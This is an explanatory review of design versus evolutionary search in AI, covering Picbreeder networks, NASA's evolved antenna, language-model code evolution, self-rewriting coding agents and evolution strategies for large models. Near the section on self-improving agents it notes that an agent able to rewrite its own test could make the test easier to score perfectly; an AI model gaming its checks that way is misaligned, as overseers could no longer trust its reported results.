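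To see whether this made a difference to behaviour, they gradually changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. They did the same for two other Picbreeder networks and their trained counterparts:

| Picture | Changing a weight in the bred network | Changing a weight in the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Skull | One weight opens the mouth, and another makes an eye wink | Meaningless distortions |
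| Butterfly | Recognisable changes that keep the wings symmetrical | Changes that frequently break the symmetry |
| Apple | One weight swings the stem around the top of the apple | Changes to the apple's size also alter the stem |

Kumar and colleagues chose the printed examples to show both methods at their best, but considered them representative and published the full set. They also checked whether the trained network had order that looking at single neurons would miss. Recombining the neurons' responses mathematically made them only slightly more orderly. Changing many weights at once in random directions still gave meaningful variations of the bred skull and meaningless ones of the trained skull. Networks with a more standard type of neuron were fractured too.

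Their *fractured entangled representation hypothesis* is that training towards a specific objective tends to produce this kind of disorder, including in large language models. They suspect that the order of discovery matters. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like faces, and looked like faces before they looked like skulls, so each step could build on the last. Gradient descent fitted a network directly to the finished picture, and that network learned the two sides separately.

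The experiment reverses Jurvetson's contrast, since evolution produced the separable parts that he associated with design. But simulated evolution towards a fixed goal usually tangles its parts, and Kumar and colleagues expect it to produce fractured networks, so the result doesn't show that evolution in general makes tidier networks than gradient descent. They cite a 2011 study in which Brian Woolley and Stanley used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to evolve networks towards existing Picbreeder images. The resulting networks had far more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that the fixed target was at least part of the problem.

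Kumar and colleagues describe their pictures as a toy domain and do not claim that Picbreeder's method is better than conventional training. They also acknowledge that other uses of gradient descent might avoid the problem. The two networks differ in several ways at once, and three pictures are not enough to show which differences matter. People chose the Picbreeder network's ancestors and may have favoured symmetrical pictures. That network also started small and grew, and its wiring is much sparser.

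The evidence from language models is indirect. GPT-3 (2020) correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed when the same numbers referred to chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had a separate method for each. GPT-4 got both right. The methods may have merged, or training may have corrected each one separately. As the skull example shows, correct output can't tell us which happened. Kumar and colleagues recognise this, but it also makes their hypothesis hard to refute by testing a model's behaviour.

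### Can gradient descent find the tidier network?

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, tested the role of wiring independently of the original team. They kept the bred network's sparse connections, reset the other weights, and trained it by gradient descent. With the right settings, many of its neurons became symmetrical. They also took dense trained networks and repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its parts more orderly. Three standard ways of removing the same number of weights didn't help, so the improvement depended on which connections remained. The best number of layers was different for each picture.

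To measure order, Do and colleagues changed each non-zero weight slightly and checked whether an AI model could still recognise the object. The network's score was the share of changes that passed this test. The measure is convenient but imperfect, because changes to a weight that has no effect on the picture also pass. The score therefore partly measures mutational robustness, and a network full of unimportant connections could score highly without having any clear parts.

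A different approach is to reward order during training. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the skull paper, reports that a network trained to draw the butterfly was again fractured. The researchers then added a second network that tried to compress the first one's internal patterns into a few numbers and reconstruct them. The first network had to draw the butterfly while keeping its patterns easy to reconstruct. In successful runs, its neurons became noticeably more regular and symmetrical, but it drew the butterfly's body slightly less accurately. The method didn't work consistently, and results depended on the random starting weights.

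Sheppard and colleagues also tested the method on arithmetic, where they could measure its benefits. They trained a small network on half of the 9,312 possible division problems modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96. Such networks often memorise the training problems quickly and learn to solve the others only much later. Ordinary training took a median of 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on the other half, and the best version of the new method took 8,000. Each step requires extra computation to train the second network, so the reduction in computation is smaller than the reduction in steps.

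Both studies used small networks, but together they weaken the idea that only an open-ended search can produce tidy internal parts. Clune and colleagues similarly found in 2013 that penalising connections made evolved networks modular even with a fixed goal. It seems that a fixed goal doesn't determine how a network is organised internally, and that some additional pressure has to favour order. In Picbreeder, that pressure may have come from people who liked symmetrical pictures.

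Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt Picbreeder, replacing its human visitors with AI models that can interpret images. The models bred recognisable pictures, but the human collection was more diverse. People also made bigger leaps. One human lineage went from a face to an eye, a frog and finally a car, while a comparable AI lineage reached its car through a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament. Making some of the models' choices random increased variety but eventually reduced quality. Giving the models many different personalities increased variety without that reduction in quality, though it also added more nondescript and noisy images to the collection. The study did not examine the networks that generated the pictures, so it is still unknown whether AI breeders would also produce the unified parts found in the human-bred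 skull.

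## Combining design with evolutionary search

Jurvetson's last claim is that design and evolution are hard to combine. When his essay appeared in MIT Technology Review in July 2006, NASA had already launched a piece of hardware whose shape came partly from engineers and partly from an evolutionary program.

### NASA's evolved antenna

The three satellites of NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission went into orbit on 22 March 2006. Each satellite was about half a metre across and had one antenna on top and another on the bottom. Each antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams, fit in a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide, and send a strong enough signal in every direction between 40 and 80 degrees from the vertical.

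Linden, Hornby and colleagues relied on experience to choose a type of antenna with four identical arms of bent wire extending from one point. An evolutionary search determined the shape of the arms. Each candidate was a set of building instructions, such as "add a wire of this length" and "turn by this angle". A program followed the instructions to build one arm, made three copies of it, simulated the complete antenna and scored it.

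During flight tests of the first evolved antenna, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit, so the satellites also needed some signal closer to the vertical. An antenna with four identical arms sends nothing straight up because of its symmetry, so searching further among such antennas could not have met the new requirement. The engineers switched to a single arm. They also ruled out branching wires, which had been hard to build precisely, and rewarded an even signal all the way round because the satellites spin.

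The engineers put a good deal of their own judgement into the new fitness function. For most directions, it set a target signal strength of 2 decibels and a minimum of 0. A candidate that reached 1 decibel in a given direction received one penalty point. A candidate at −1 received five points, two for the gap between the target and the minimum and three for each decibel below the minimum. The engineers then gave some directions more weight than others. With these changes, they had a new antenna designed and built within a month.

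The mission's managers had originally hired a contractor to design a conventional antenna. On a mock-up of the satellite, two of the contractor's antennas achieved 38% efficiency, one of each kind together achieved 80%, and two evolved antennas achieved 93%. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with about five for the conventional one, and it didn't need an extra circuit that the conventional one required. The team that evolved the antenna reported this comparison, and the contractor's design may not be the best that people could have produced. Still, the evolved antenna met a written specification, passed laboratory tests and flew. Linden and colleagues thought expert designers were unlikely to have come up with its shape.

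### Evolved parts behind designed interfaces

Readers of Jurvetson's blog post *the dichotomy of design and evolution* (2006) suggested ways to combine the two methods. One proposed imposing interfaces on an evolving system so that people could see what it was doing at different scales. Jurvetson found this interesting but wondered whether such a search would be powerful enough if a designer had to specify the overall architecture beforehand. Another reader proposed evolving sub-systems separately, each with a well-defined interface, and connecting them by hand.

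Julian Togelius had already tried something similar in 2004. In *Evolution of a Subsumption Architecture Neurocontroller*, he wanted a simulated robot to find out which of two lights was the right one and drive to it without getting stuck on obstacles. A single neural network evolved for the whole task made no progress. On a simpler version without obstacles, the network learned to approach the specified light. When he added the obstacles, it didn't learn to avoid them and also lost its ability to approach the light.

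Togelius next divided the controller into three small networks, one for approaching the light, one for avoiding obstacles and one for learning which light was right. Evolving all three at once failed too. Evolving them one at a time, and freezing each network before starting the next, worked. Obstacle avoidance and learning each appeared within about five generations. The evolved learning mechanism was much simpler than the one Togelius would have designed. The robot approached one light by default, and switched permanently to the other if it ever touched the wrong one.

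Dividing the controller also reduces the number of connections that evolution has to set. A fully connected network of 100 neurons has about 10,000 connections, while ten separate networks of ten neurons have about 1,000 in total. This experiment doesn't support Jurvetson's worry about fixing the architecture in advance, because the fixed architecture made the search succeed. But the experiment covered only one simulated task, which Togelius knew how to divide, and he acknowledged that other problems might not divide so neatly.

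### Language models as a source of mutations

The antenna and the robot both relied on random mutation. In *code evolution*, a language model rewrites programs and an automatic test scores the results. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) made the method well known, but the company did not release its code. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, presented an open system that works in much the same way:

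1. Pick a parent program from an archive of earlier programs.
2. Show a language model the parent's code and score, along with a few other programs for inspiration, and ask for a better version. The model may edit a few lines, rewrite the program or combine it with another.
3. Discard the new program if it is nearly identical to an existing one.
4. Run the program and score it.
5. Add it to the archive and go back to step 1.

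ShinkaEvolve can make a program's chance of becoming a parent proportional to the product of two numbers. One rises with the program's score, and the other is 1/(1 + N), where N is the number of offspring the program already has. If two programs have the same score, one without offspring is five times as likely to become a parent as one with four. This keeps the search from following only one line of descent. ShinkaEvolve also divides its archive into separate populations, called islands, which occasionally exchange programs.

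People still write the first program, mark which parts of it the model may change, and write the test. A standard test problem is to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve reached a sum of 2.63586. ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598 after trying only 150 programs.

### What returns from design

Code evolution recovers some of the advantages that Jurvetson associated with design, including results that people can read. ShinkaEvolve's circle-packing program starts by arranging the circles in a spiral, with some in the corners and along the edges. It then alternates between a standard numerical method that improves the arrangement and random changes that keep the search from getting stuck. Hillis could not explain his evolved sorting programs this well.

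Lange and colleagues also used ShinkaEvolve to improve the training of *mixture-of-experts* models. These are neural networks made of many smaller networks, called experts, of which only a few process each piece of text. Training can overuse some experts and neglect others, so developers add a penalty for uneven use. ShinkaEvolve started from a widely used penalty and added a term that applies only when an expert's share of the work falls below a threshold, which was 0.1% in a model with 64 experts. An engineer can see what the term is for and reuse it in another model. Lange and colleagues found the new penalty using a model with 556 million parameters, and it also gave a consistent advantage in one with 2.7 billion.

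The changes are also more likely to help than random mutations, because the language model has learned from a great deal of human code. Most still fail to improve the program, so the search depends on the test to identify the ones that do. *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examined 495 occasions on which a model wrote seven new versions of a circle-packing program at once. The first version improved on its parent 9% of the time, and at least one of the seven did so 33% of the time.

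Some results are easy to check without trusting the search that found them. Anyone can verify a packing of 26 circles in a square by checking that none of the 325 pairs overlap and that every circle lies inside the square. Formal proofs can also verify some programs.

When the test is noisy, however, this advantage disappears, because a search that keeps the candidates with the best scores partly selects for luck. Lange and colleagues evolved a procedure for solving problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with up to ten calls to a small language model. They scored each candidate on 30 problems, three times each, and reported that the best one beat a simple majority vote among several answers. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested it again in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. On the next year's problems, the accuracy of procedures found by automatic search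 fell by more than 10%. The accuracy of majority voting fell by about 5%, and it now did better than all of them.

### How much the evolution contributes

Because the language model already knows so much, it might find good programs without any evolution. Gideoni and colleagues tested this on nine mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve had worked on. They gave ShinkaEvolve and two much simpler methods the same budget of 20 dollars per problem, the same instructions and models from the same family:

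- **Simple sampling** asks the model for a program again and again, always with the same prompt, and keeps the best result.
- **Sequential sampling** asks for 20 programs, then for another 20 after showing the model three of the earlier ones, and so on for ten rounds before starting afresh. It picks those three at random from the programs that ran without errors, so a high score gives a program no advantage.

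Simple sampling tied with ShinkaEvolve on two problems and beat it on two. Sequential sampling tied on two and beat it on four. The simple methods took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because a computer can test many of their programs at once. On ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs per method, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. Two of the three researchers had ties to Sakana AI, the company behind ShinkaEvolve, so they had no obvious motive to make it look bad.

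How people set up a problem often mattered more than the search. One of the nine problems concerns a function and its *Fourier transform*, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Each can be negative only within some distance of zero, and mathematicians want to know how small the product of these two distances can be. They had found a function for which the product was 0.3523. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reduced this to 0.3521.

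All the methods searched among functions built from the same few terms. Gideoni and colleagues allowed more terms and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With the same 20-dollar budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods then reached 0.3482. The new formulation improved the result about 20 times as much as search alone had, much as the single-armed design did for NASA's antenna.

Hints in the prompt had a large effect too. ShinkaEvolve comes with expert advice on circle packing, such as trying larger circles in the centre and smaller ones at the edges. It found its best packing in all three runs with this advice, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. The same advice made both sampling methods worse. A comparison in which each system uses its own prompt may therefore measure differences between the prompts rather than between the systems.

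Still, the study doesn't show that search hardly matters. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and a different run might have changed some results. On one problem, every method they tested fell far short of AlphaEvolve. The task was to fit as many equal spheres as possible around a central one in 11 dimensions, all touching it. AlphaEvolve had raised the record from 592 to 593, while ShinkaEvolve managed 402 and the sampling methods 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so we can't tell how much of the gap was due to its search.

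### Evidence that selection helps

Other researchers have removed parts of their systems to see what each contributes. On the circle-packing problem, Lange and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a parent program. Returning to the initial program every time worked worst. Choosing the current best gave quick gains but soon stalled, while the method that balances score against number of offspring kept improving. Rejecting near-copies also helped substantially.

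In *CodeEvolve*, Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on another open system, which combines islands with a MAP-Elites archive that keeps the best program of each kind. They compared the full system with a plainer evolutionary search and with a version that kept prompting the model with the initial program. The full system had the best average result on all their problems and was the only version to beat AlphaEvolve at packing 32 circles. With 26 circles, the plainer search needed more than twice as many trials to match the full system.

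These findings conflict less with those of Gideoni and colleagues than they seem to. Lange and colleagues tested circle packing, one of the three problems on which ShinkaEvolve beat both sampling methods. The studies also compared evolution with different alternatives. In the ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve experiments, the version without evolution had to start from the same initial program every time, and in CodeEvolve that program can be as trivial as one that returns zero. Simple sampling lets the model write a complete program using any approach. The starting point can limit a search. In the programming contests, Lange and colleagues noticed that ShinkaEvolve's changes stayed close to its initial program.

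The strength of the language model probably matters as well. Gideoni and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the sampling methods, while the CodeEvolve experiments used Qwen3-Coder-30B, a much smaller model. A strong model may write in one attempt what a weaker one can reach only by revising earlier attempts. But a weak model benefits more from some kinds of search than others. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, ShinkaEvolve averaged 2.476 on the 26 circles, compared with 2.636 for CodeEvolve.

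The most carefully matched comparison of evolutionary systems tests TurboEvolve, which asks the model for several different programs in one reply and adjusts the number according to recent progress. Yang and colleagues compared it with three other systems on eight tasks, using two language models, five runs each and equal spending. TurboEvolve had the best result in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and model. The other three systems were also evolutionary, so the comparison does not show whether simple sampling would have done as well.

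Part of TurboEvolve's advantage comes from asking for several programs in one reply, so the model can see its earlier attempts and avoid repeating them. Yang and colleagues compared this with a version that requested each program separately, using the same parent and the same inspirations. On the Fourier problem, where lower is better, the average result after nearly the same number of programs was 0.331 with joint requests and 0.347 with separate ones.

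The same problem also shows how much depends on the model. The table gives the best of five runs, and lower numbers are better:

| System | With Gemini 2.5 Flash | With Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| LoongFlow | 0.3587 | 0.3653 |
| PartEvo | 0.3521 | 0.3328 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.3581 | 0.3344 |
| TurboEvolve | 0.3521 | 0.3288 |

With the older model, the two best systems stopped at 0.3521, the same value at which every method stopped in the experiments of Gideoni and colleagues. With the newer model, three of the four systems went well below 0.3482, the value that the improved human formulation had made possible. The newer model may have improved the formulation by itself, by writing programs that used more terms. The two studies may also have allowed different kinds of function, in which case their numbers are not directly comparable.

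There is good evidence that showing a model its earlier attempts helps. Sequential sampling ranked above simple sampling on the mathematical problems. It also matched or beat AIDE, a code-evolution system built for machine-learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions, while simple sampling did so in only two. The evidence for elaborate ways of choosing parents is weaker, and their benefit seems to depend on the problem and the model. Gideoni and colleagues also cite later work by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment and found a very simple system competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open mathematical statements.

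Combining design with evolution has therefore proved fairly easy, at least for problems with a clear numerical score. But much of the success comes from the design side, through the problem's formulation, the test and the language model's knowledge. A search that needs 150 informed attempts is much closer to conventional engineering than one that needs millions of random mutations.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

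An *AI agent* consists of a language model and the program around it, which gives the model tools, instructions and a way of working through a task. Since that program is ordinary code, an agent that can write code can also try to improve itself. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) uses tests instead. This replaces the strictest form of design with evolutionary search.

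The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. It picks an agent from the archive, uses that agent's past results to generate an instruction for improving it, and has the agent follow the instruction by changing its own code. It then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) reports that this process raised the share of tasks solved on Polyglot, a set of programming problems in several languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software, the machine's developers reported a rise from 20% to 50%.

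The agents could not change the step that generates the instructions, and people had written that step for coding. Zhang and colleagues argue that keeping it fixed limits the method to tasks that require the same skill as self-improvement. Programming may be such a task, since an agent that gets better at it may also get better at rewriting its own code. Writing poetry probably isn't.

They therefore built *hyperagents*, in which the procedure for making improvements is part of the code that the agent can rewrite. On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, similar to the gain of the original system. Zhang and colleagues then tried two other tasks. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write reward functions, the scores from which a simulated robot learns to move. The table shows median results on new test tasks over five runs, where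 higher is better:

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted to these tasks by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improvement procedure | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |

Hyperagents clearly beat the unadapted Darwin Gödel Machine, but their lead over the version that human engineers had adapted to these tasks was not statistically significant, so the two performed roughly equally well. The zeros for paper decisions exaggerate the differences. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, and part of the early progress came from fixing this.

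In the last row, the version without an archive replaced every parent with its new agent, even if the new agent was worse, so there was no selection at all. The result therefore supports a narrower conclusion than "evolution is essential." A version that kept only the best agent so far would have been a better test of whether a varied archive is necessary.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the agents had become better at making improvements. They took agents that had evolved on the paper and robot tasks, froze their improvement procedures, and used them to create agents for grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 attempts, the original procedure typically produced no improvement, while the evolved ones produced substantial gains. The evolved procedures included generally useful techniques, such as keeping a memory of past attempts and tracking performance. This is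 stronger evidence of self-improvement than a rising test score. As Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a system can keep producing better agents even if its improvement procedure never gets better.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each agent learns only from its own line of descent. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) saw no reason to impose this biological restriction on software, so in *Group-Evolving Agents* they let agents study one another's code changes, logs and failures. Their system solved 71.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. Their own version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which used the same models and produced about as many agents, solved 56.7%.

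That result almost equals the 71.8% of OpenHands, the best human-designed agent in Weng and colleagues' comparison, but OpenHands ran on a different model, so the scores reflect the models as well as the agents' code. Evolution produced only part of the rise from the initial 20.0%, because the researchers switched both systems to a stronger language model for the last third of the run.

In all three systems, people kept control of important parts:

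| System | What the agents could rewrite | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Their own tools, instructions and way of working | The language model, the tests, the choice of parents, and the step that generates instructions for improvement |
| Hyperagents | All of these, plus the procedure for making improvements | The language model, the tasks, the tests and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |
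| Group-Evolving Agents | Their own tools, instructions and way of working | The language models and when to switch between them, the tests, the size of the groups, and the rule for choosing parents |

Zhang and colleagues report early experiments in which agents also changed how the system chose parents, but acknowledge that their results do not show unlimited or accelerating self-improvement. It is harder to give agents control of the tests, because an agent that could rewrite its own test could get a perfect score by making the test easier, and the search would then favour agents that did so.

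## Whether trained AI systems are designed or evolved

Jurvetson asked in an essay how anyone would build an AI more intelligent than people. For several decades most researchers tried explicit design, writing down what experts knew as rules and then writing a program to reason with them. Today's leading systems are trained by an algorithm that adjusts billions of weights until a network performs well. People choose much about such a system in advance, but nobody chooses the weights, so neither "designed" nor "evolved" fully describes it.

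### Expert systems and Cyc

An *expert system* combines a list of if-then rules with an inference engine, a program that chains the rules to reach a conclusion. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s, had several hundred rules for identifying bacterial infections and choosing antibiotics. In a blind test published in 1979, MYCIN's treatments for meningitis received an acceptability rating of 65%, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for those of five Stanford specialists.

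MYCIN had the strengths that Jurvetson attributes to designed systems. It could list the rules behind any recommendation, and its makers took out the medical rules and reused the inference engine in a program about lung disease. But it was also brittle. In 1984 the computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out that if a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably have died long before then. MYCIN had no rules about treating the diarrhoea, which a doctor would know to do as well.

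Douglas Lenat thought that expert systems failed in this way because they lacked common sense. He joked that a medical program asked about a rusty old car might diagnose measles. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to record the everyday knowledge that encyclopaedias leave out because readers already have it. He hoped that after about ten years Cyc would contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. By 2017 it held about 25 million statements and had some commercial uses, but it still could not learn independently by reading as he had hoped.

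### Holland's rules that learn

John Holland, the inventor of the genetic algorithm, proposed a different cure in *Escaping Brittleness* (1986). He blamed brittleness on the need for people to foresee every situation and repair the rules by hand when they missed one. His *classifier systems* learn their rules from experience. Each rule has a condition such as 1##0, where # matches either digit. This condition matches four inputs, while the more specific 1010 matches only one. When several rules match, the system favours specific rules with a good record. A reward strengthens the rule that earned it, and part of the reward passes back to the earlier rules that led to it. From time to time, a genetic algorithm recombines strong rules and replaces weak ones with the offspring.

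Keeping both specific and general rules protects a system against brittleness. A specific rule handles a familiar exception, and a general one can still give a usable answer when no specific rule applies. The MacArthur Foundation's *About John's Work* credits Holland with working out how a system can learn behaviour that nobody programmed and how it can test new behaviour without breaking down. That is generous, because classifier systems had trouble learning long chains of rules, and neural networks trained by gradient descent overtook them. But the field did move from written rules to learned ones, as Holland wanted.

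### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that building in human knowledge helps at first and pleases the researcher, but progress then stalls. He argued that methods that can use ever more computing power eventually outperform this approach, because computing keeps getting cheaper. He named two such methods, search and learning, and gave examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

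One of Sutton's examples, the chess computer Deep Blue, which defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a designed system. Its engineers wrote and understood the procedure that looked ahead through possible moves, and they also gave it thousands of chess patterns to recognise. Its success favours a simple design with a great deal of computing over one that imitates human players, but does not show that evolution beats design. Sutton's examples from speech, vision and Go are more relevant to whether trained systems are designed or evolved, because the later systems in those fields got most of their content from training.

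The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days, in *A Better Lesson* (2019), that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere rather than disappeared. His main example was the convolutional network, a human invention that applies the same small detector at every position in an image, so it doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. Sutton's essay lists convolution among the few built-in ideas that modern vision systems kept. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, argued in the same year that built-in knowledge matters most where data are scarce. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts Sutton's account of the record but asks which problems search and learning cannot solve.

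A later experiment supports both Sutton and Welling. In 2020 Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues trained image classifiers that did not use convolution. These networks did slightly worse than convolutional ones of similar size when trained on about a million images, but as well or better when trained on 300 million. Building in convolution helped until there was enough data for the networks to learn a substitute.

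### A language model, part by part

A modern language model contains far more learned material than written code. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a teaching version of such a model, defines the network in about 300 lines and trains it with about 300 more. Training then sets 124 million weights, and the largest models have thousands of times as many.

| Part of the system | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
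| Architecture | People choose and combine components, often after testing many variants |
| Training data | People collect and filter text that others mostly wrote for other purposes |
| Training objective | People write it, for example as a penalty for predicting the next word badly |
| Weights | Gradient descent finds them |
| Internal mechanisms | They form as the weights change, and nobody specifies them |
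| Surrounding program | Programmers, increasingly with AI assistance, write the tools, instructions and filters |

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, makes much the same distinction in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He writes that developers set the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, while the model's "actual cognitive mechanisms" emerge from these.

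Even the architecture is only partly designed in the strict sense, which requires the builder to understand beforehand what each part will do. The transformer is the standard architecture for language models. In 2020 one of its inventors, Noam Shazeer, tested several variants of one component and recommended the best. He offered no explanation of why they worked, and attributed their success, "as all else, to divine benevolence". Researchers who try variants and keep whatever scores well, without knowing why, are doing evolutionary search.

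People don't design a neural network's weights, because nobody knows beforehand what any of them should be. But gradient descent, which sets them, isn't evolutionary search in the strict sense either, because it doesn't select among varied candidates. Like evolution, it needs only a measure of success, and nobody has to know how the network achieves it.

### Gradient descent compared with natural selection

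The table also includes evolution strategies, a method that researchers now use to train large models.

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information per step | Who survives and reproduces | A slope for every weight | One score for each altered copy |
| Population | Many organisms at once | One network | One network and its temporary copies |
| What carries over | Genes, and in some species culture | Every weight | Every weight |
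| Goal | None fixed in advance | A measure that people chose | A score that people chose |

Gradient descent gets far more information than selection does. A test that keeps half the candidates supplies at most one bit per candidate. Gradient descent obtains all its slopes by *backpropagation*, which works backwards from the network's error and takes about twice as much computing as running the network once. Finding the slopes by changing one weight at a time would take a billion runs for a network with a billion weights. For a network with d weights, a typical random step changes the error by only about 1/√d as much as an equally long step in the best direction, which is about 1/32,000 as much for a billion weights.

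Inheritance differs too. Gradient descent sets a network's connections directly, and each step of training starts from everything the network has learned so far. An animal's offspring inherit its genes but not its memories. The human genome is far too small to list the brain's roughly hundred trillion connections, so selection can shape only the rules by which a brain grows and learns.

A single step of natural selection is nevertheless mathematically very similar to a single step of gradient descent. Suppose three equally common types of animal have a trait with values 1, 2 and 3, and leave 0.5, 1 and 1.5 offspring each. The trait's average rises from 2 to 2.33. That rise of 1/3 equals the variance of the trait (2/3) multiplied by the slope of fitness against the trait (1/2). Plain gradient descent also multiplies a slope by a number, the learning rate, but a person chooses that number,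 whereas the variance is a property of the population.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends this to many traits and many algorithms with the formula

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

Here Δθ is the change in the traits or weights, f is the slope of performance, M rescales the step in each direction, b covers additions such as momentum, and ξ is random noise. Natural selection, gradient descent and most other learning algorithms fit this form. They differ in where they get their information, such as from a whole population or from the slope at one point.

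Grimmer (2026) proves in *Direct From Darwin* that gradient descent becomes a faithful simulation of an asexual population when the right kind of noise is added. If the variance of the simulated population stays constant, the noise has to match the variation that new mutations would supply. For Adam, a widely used training algorithm, the simulation also requires a small change to the momentum term.

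These results show that following a slope doesn't prevent gradient descent from resembling evolution, but they don't show that a language model is an evolved system. Frank calls his law a notational way of dividing up change, and the formula is too broad to distinguish evolution from other kinds of learning. Ordinary training doesn't include the noise Grimmer adds, and his proof has no bearing on whether the goal is fixed or what kind of thing the process shapes.

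### Evolution strategies for large models

If the search method determined what kind of system results, replacing gradient descent with something closer to evolution should make a large difference. Researchers have recently tried this on language models. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, were the first to use an evolution strategy to adjust all the weights of models with billions of them. Their method repeats three steps:

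1. Make 30 copies of the model and add a little random noise to every weight of each copy.
2. Score each copy on the task.
3. Move the original model's weights by a weighted average of the 30 noise patterns. Patterns with above-average scores count positively, and those with below-average scores count negatively.

The test was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Models are usually trained for such tasks with reinforcement learning, so Qiu and colleagues used a form of it called GRPO for comparison. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and gradient descent makes the better ones more likely. On a model with 7 billion weights, the evolution strategy raised accuracy from 31.2% to 66.8%, while the better of two GRPO versions reached 54.2%. Earlier work had used populations of 10,000 or more for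 networks a thousandth of the size.

The method doesn't depend on finding copies that beat the original, although it looks like selection. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) tracked how many copies beat the original during training. A substantial share did early on, but the original kept improving even later, when almost none did.

Some invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose the original model scores 80. Any jump of the size used in training lowers the score by about 10 points, and the jump's direction typically adds or subtracts one point. Every copy scores around 69 to 71. But the loss grows with the square of the jump's length, while the benefit of a good direction grows only in proportion to the length. With the settings that Dailey and colleagues used, averaging the 30 patterns produces a step about an eleventh as long as the original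 jumps, which keeps about half a point of benefit and loses less than a tenth of a point. The new model scores about 80.4, although every copy scored far below 80.

Dailey and colleagues also tried smaller jumps, which produced more copies that beat the original, but training made less progress. Following only the best of the 30 patterns worked, though not as well as averaging them all. The method is not quite evolutionary search as defined here, because no copy survives and the next parent is an untested model.

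It isn't an accurate version of gradient descent either. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) proved in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that the average update over infinitely many copies approaches the true gradient as the number of weights grows, provided the noise shrinks fast enough. But with a finite number of copies, much of an update can point in irrelevant directions. In the simplest model that Dailey and colleagues analyse, this part is √(d/N) times as large as the useful part, where d is the number of weights and N the number of copies. With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, it is about 15,000 times as large.

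Most of this sideways movement does little harm to the task, because performance hardly changes in most directions. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, treat the movement as a random walk, whose distance from its starting point after T steps should be α√(dT/N), where α is the step size. They trained a model with about 4 billion weights on four tasks in turn, for 100 steps each. The formula predicts a distance of about 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth, and they measured 87.3 and 173.0.

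| Result | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Countdown when trained on it alone | 75.1% | 74.5% |
| Size of the weight change after the first task | 87.3 | 1.0 |
| Weights almost unchanged after the first task | 3.8% | 88.0% |
| General-knowledge test after all four tasks (77.5% before) | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| Instruction-following test after all four tasks (79.7% before) | 81.9% | 78.4% |

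The two methods therefore reached almost the same accuracy with very different weights. Hoy and colleagues also blended the two final models in varying proportions and found no sharp drop in accuracy, so both solutions seem to lie on the same broad plateau of accuracy.

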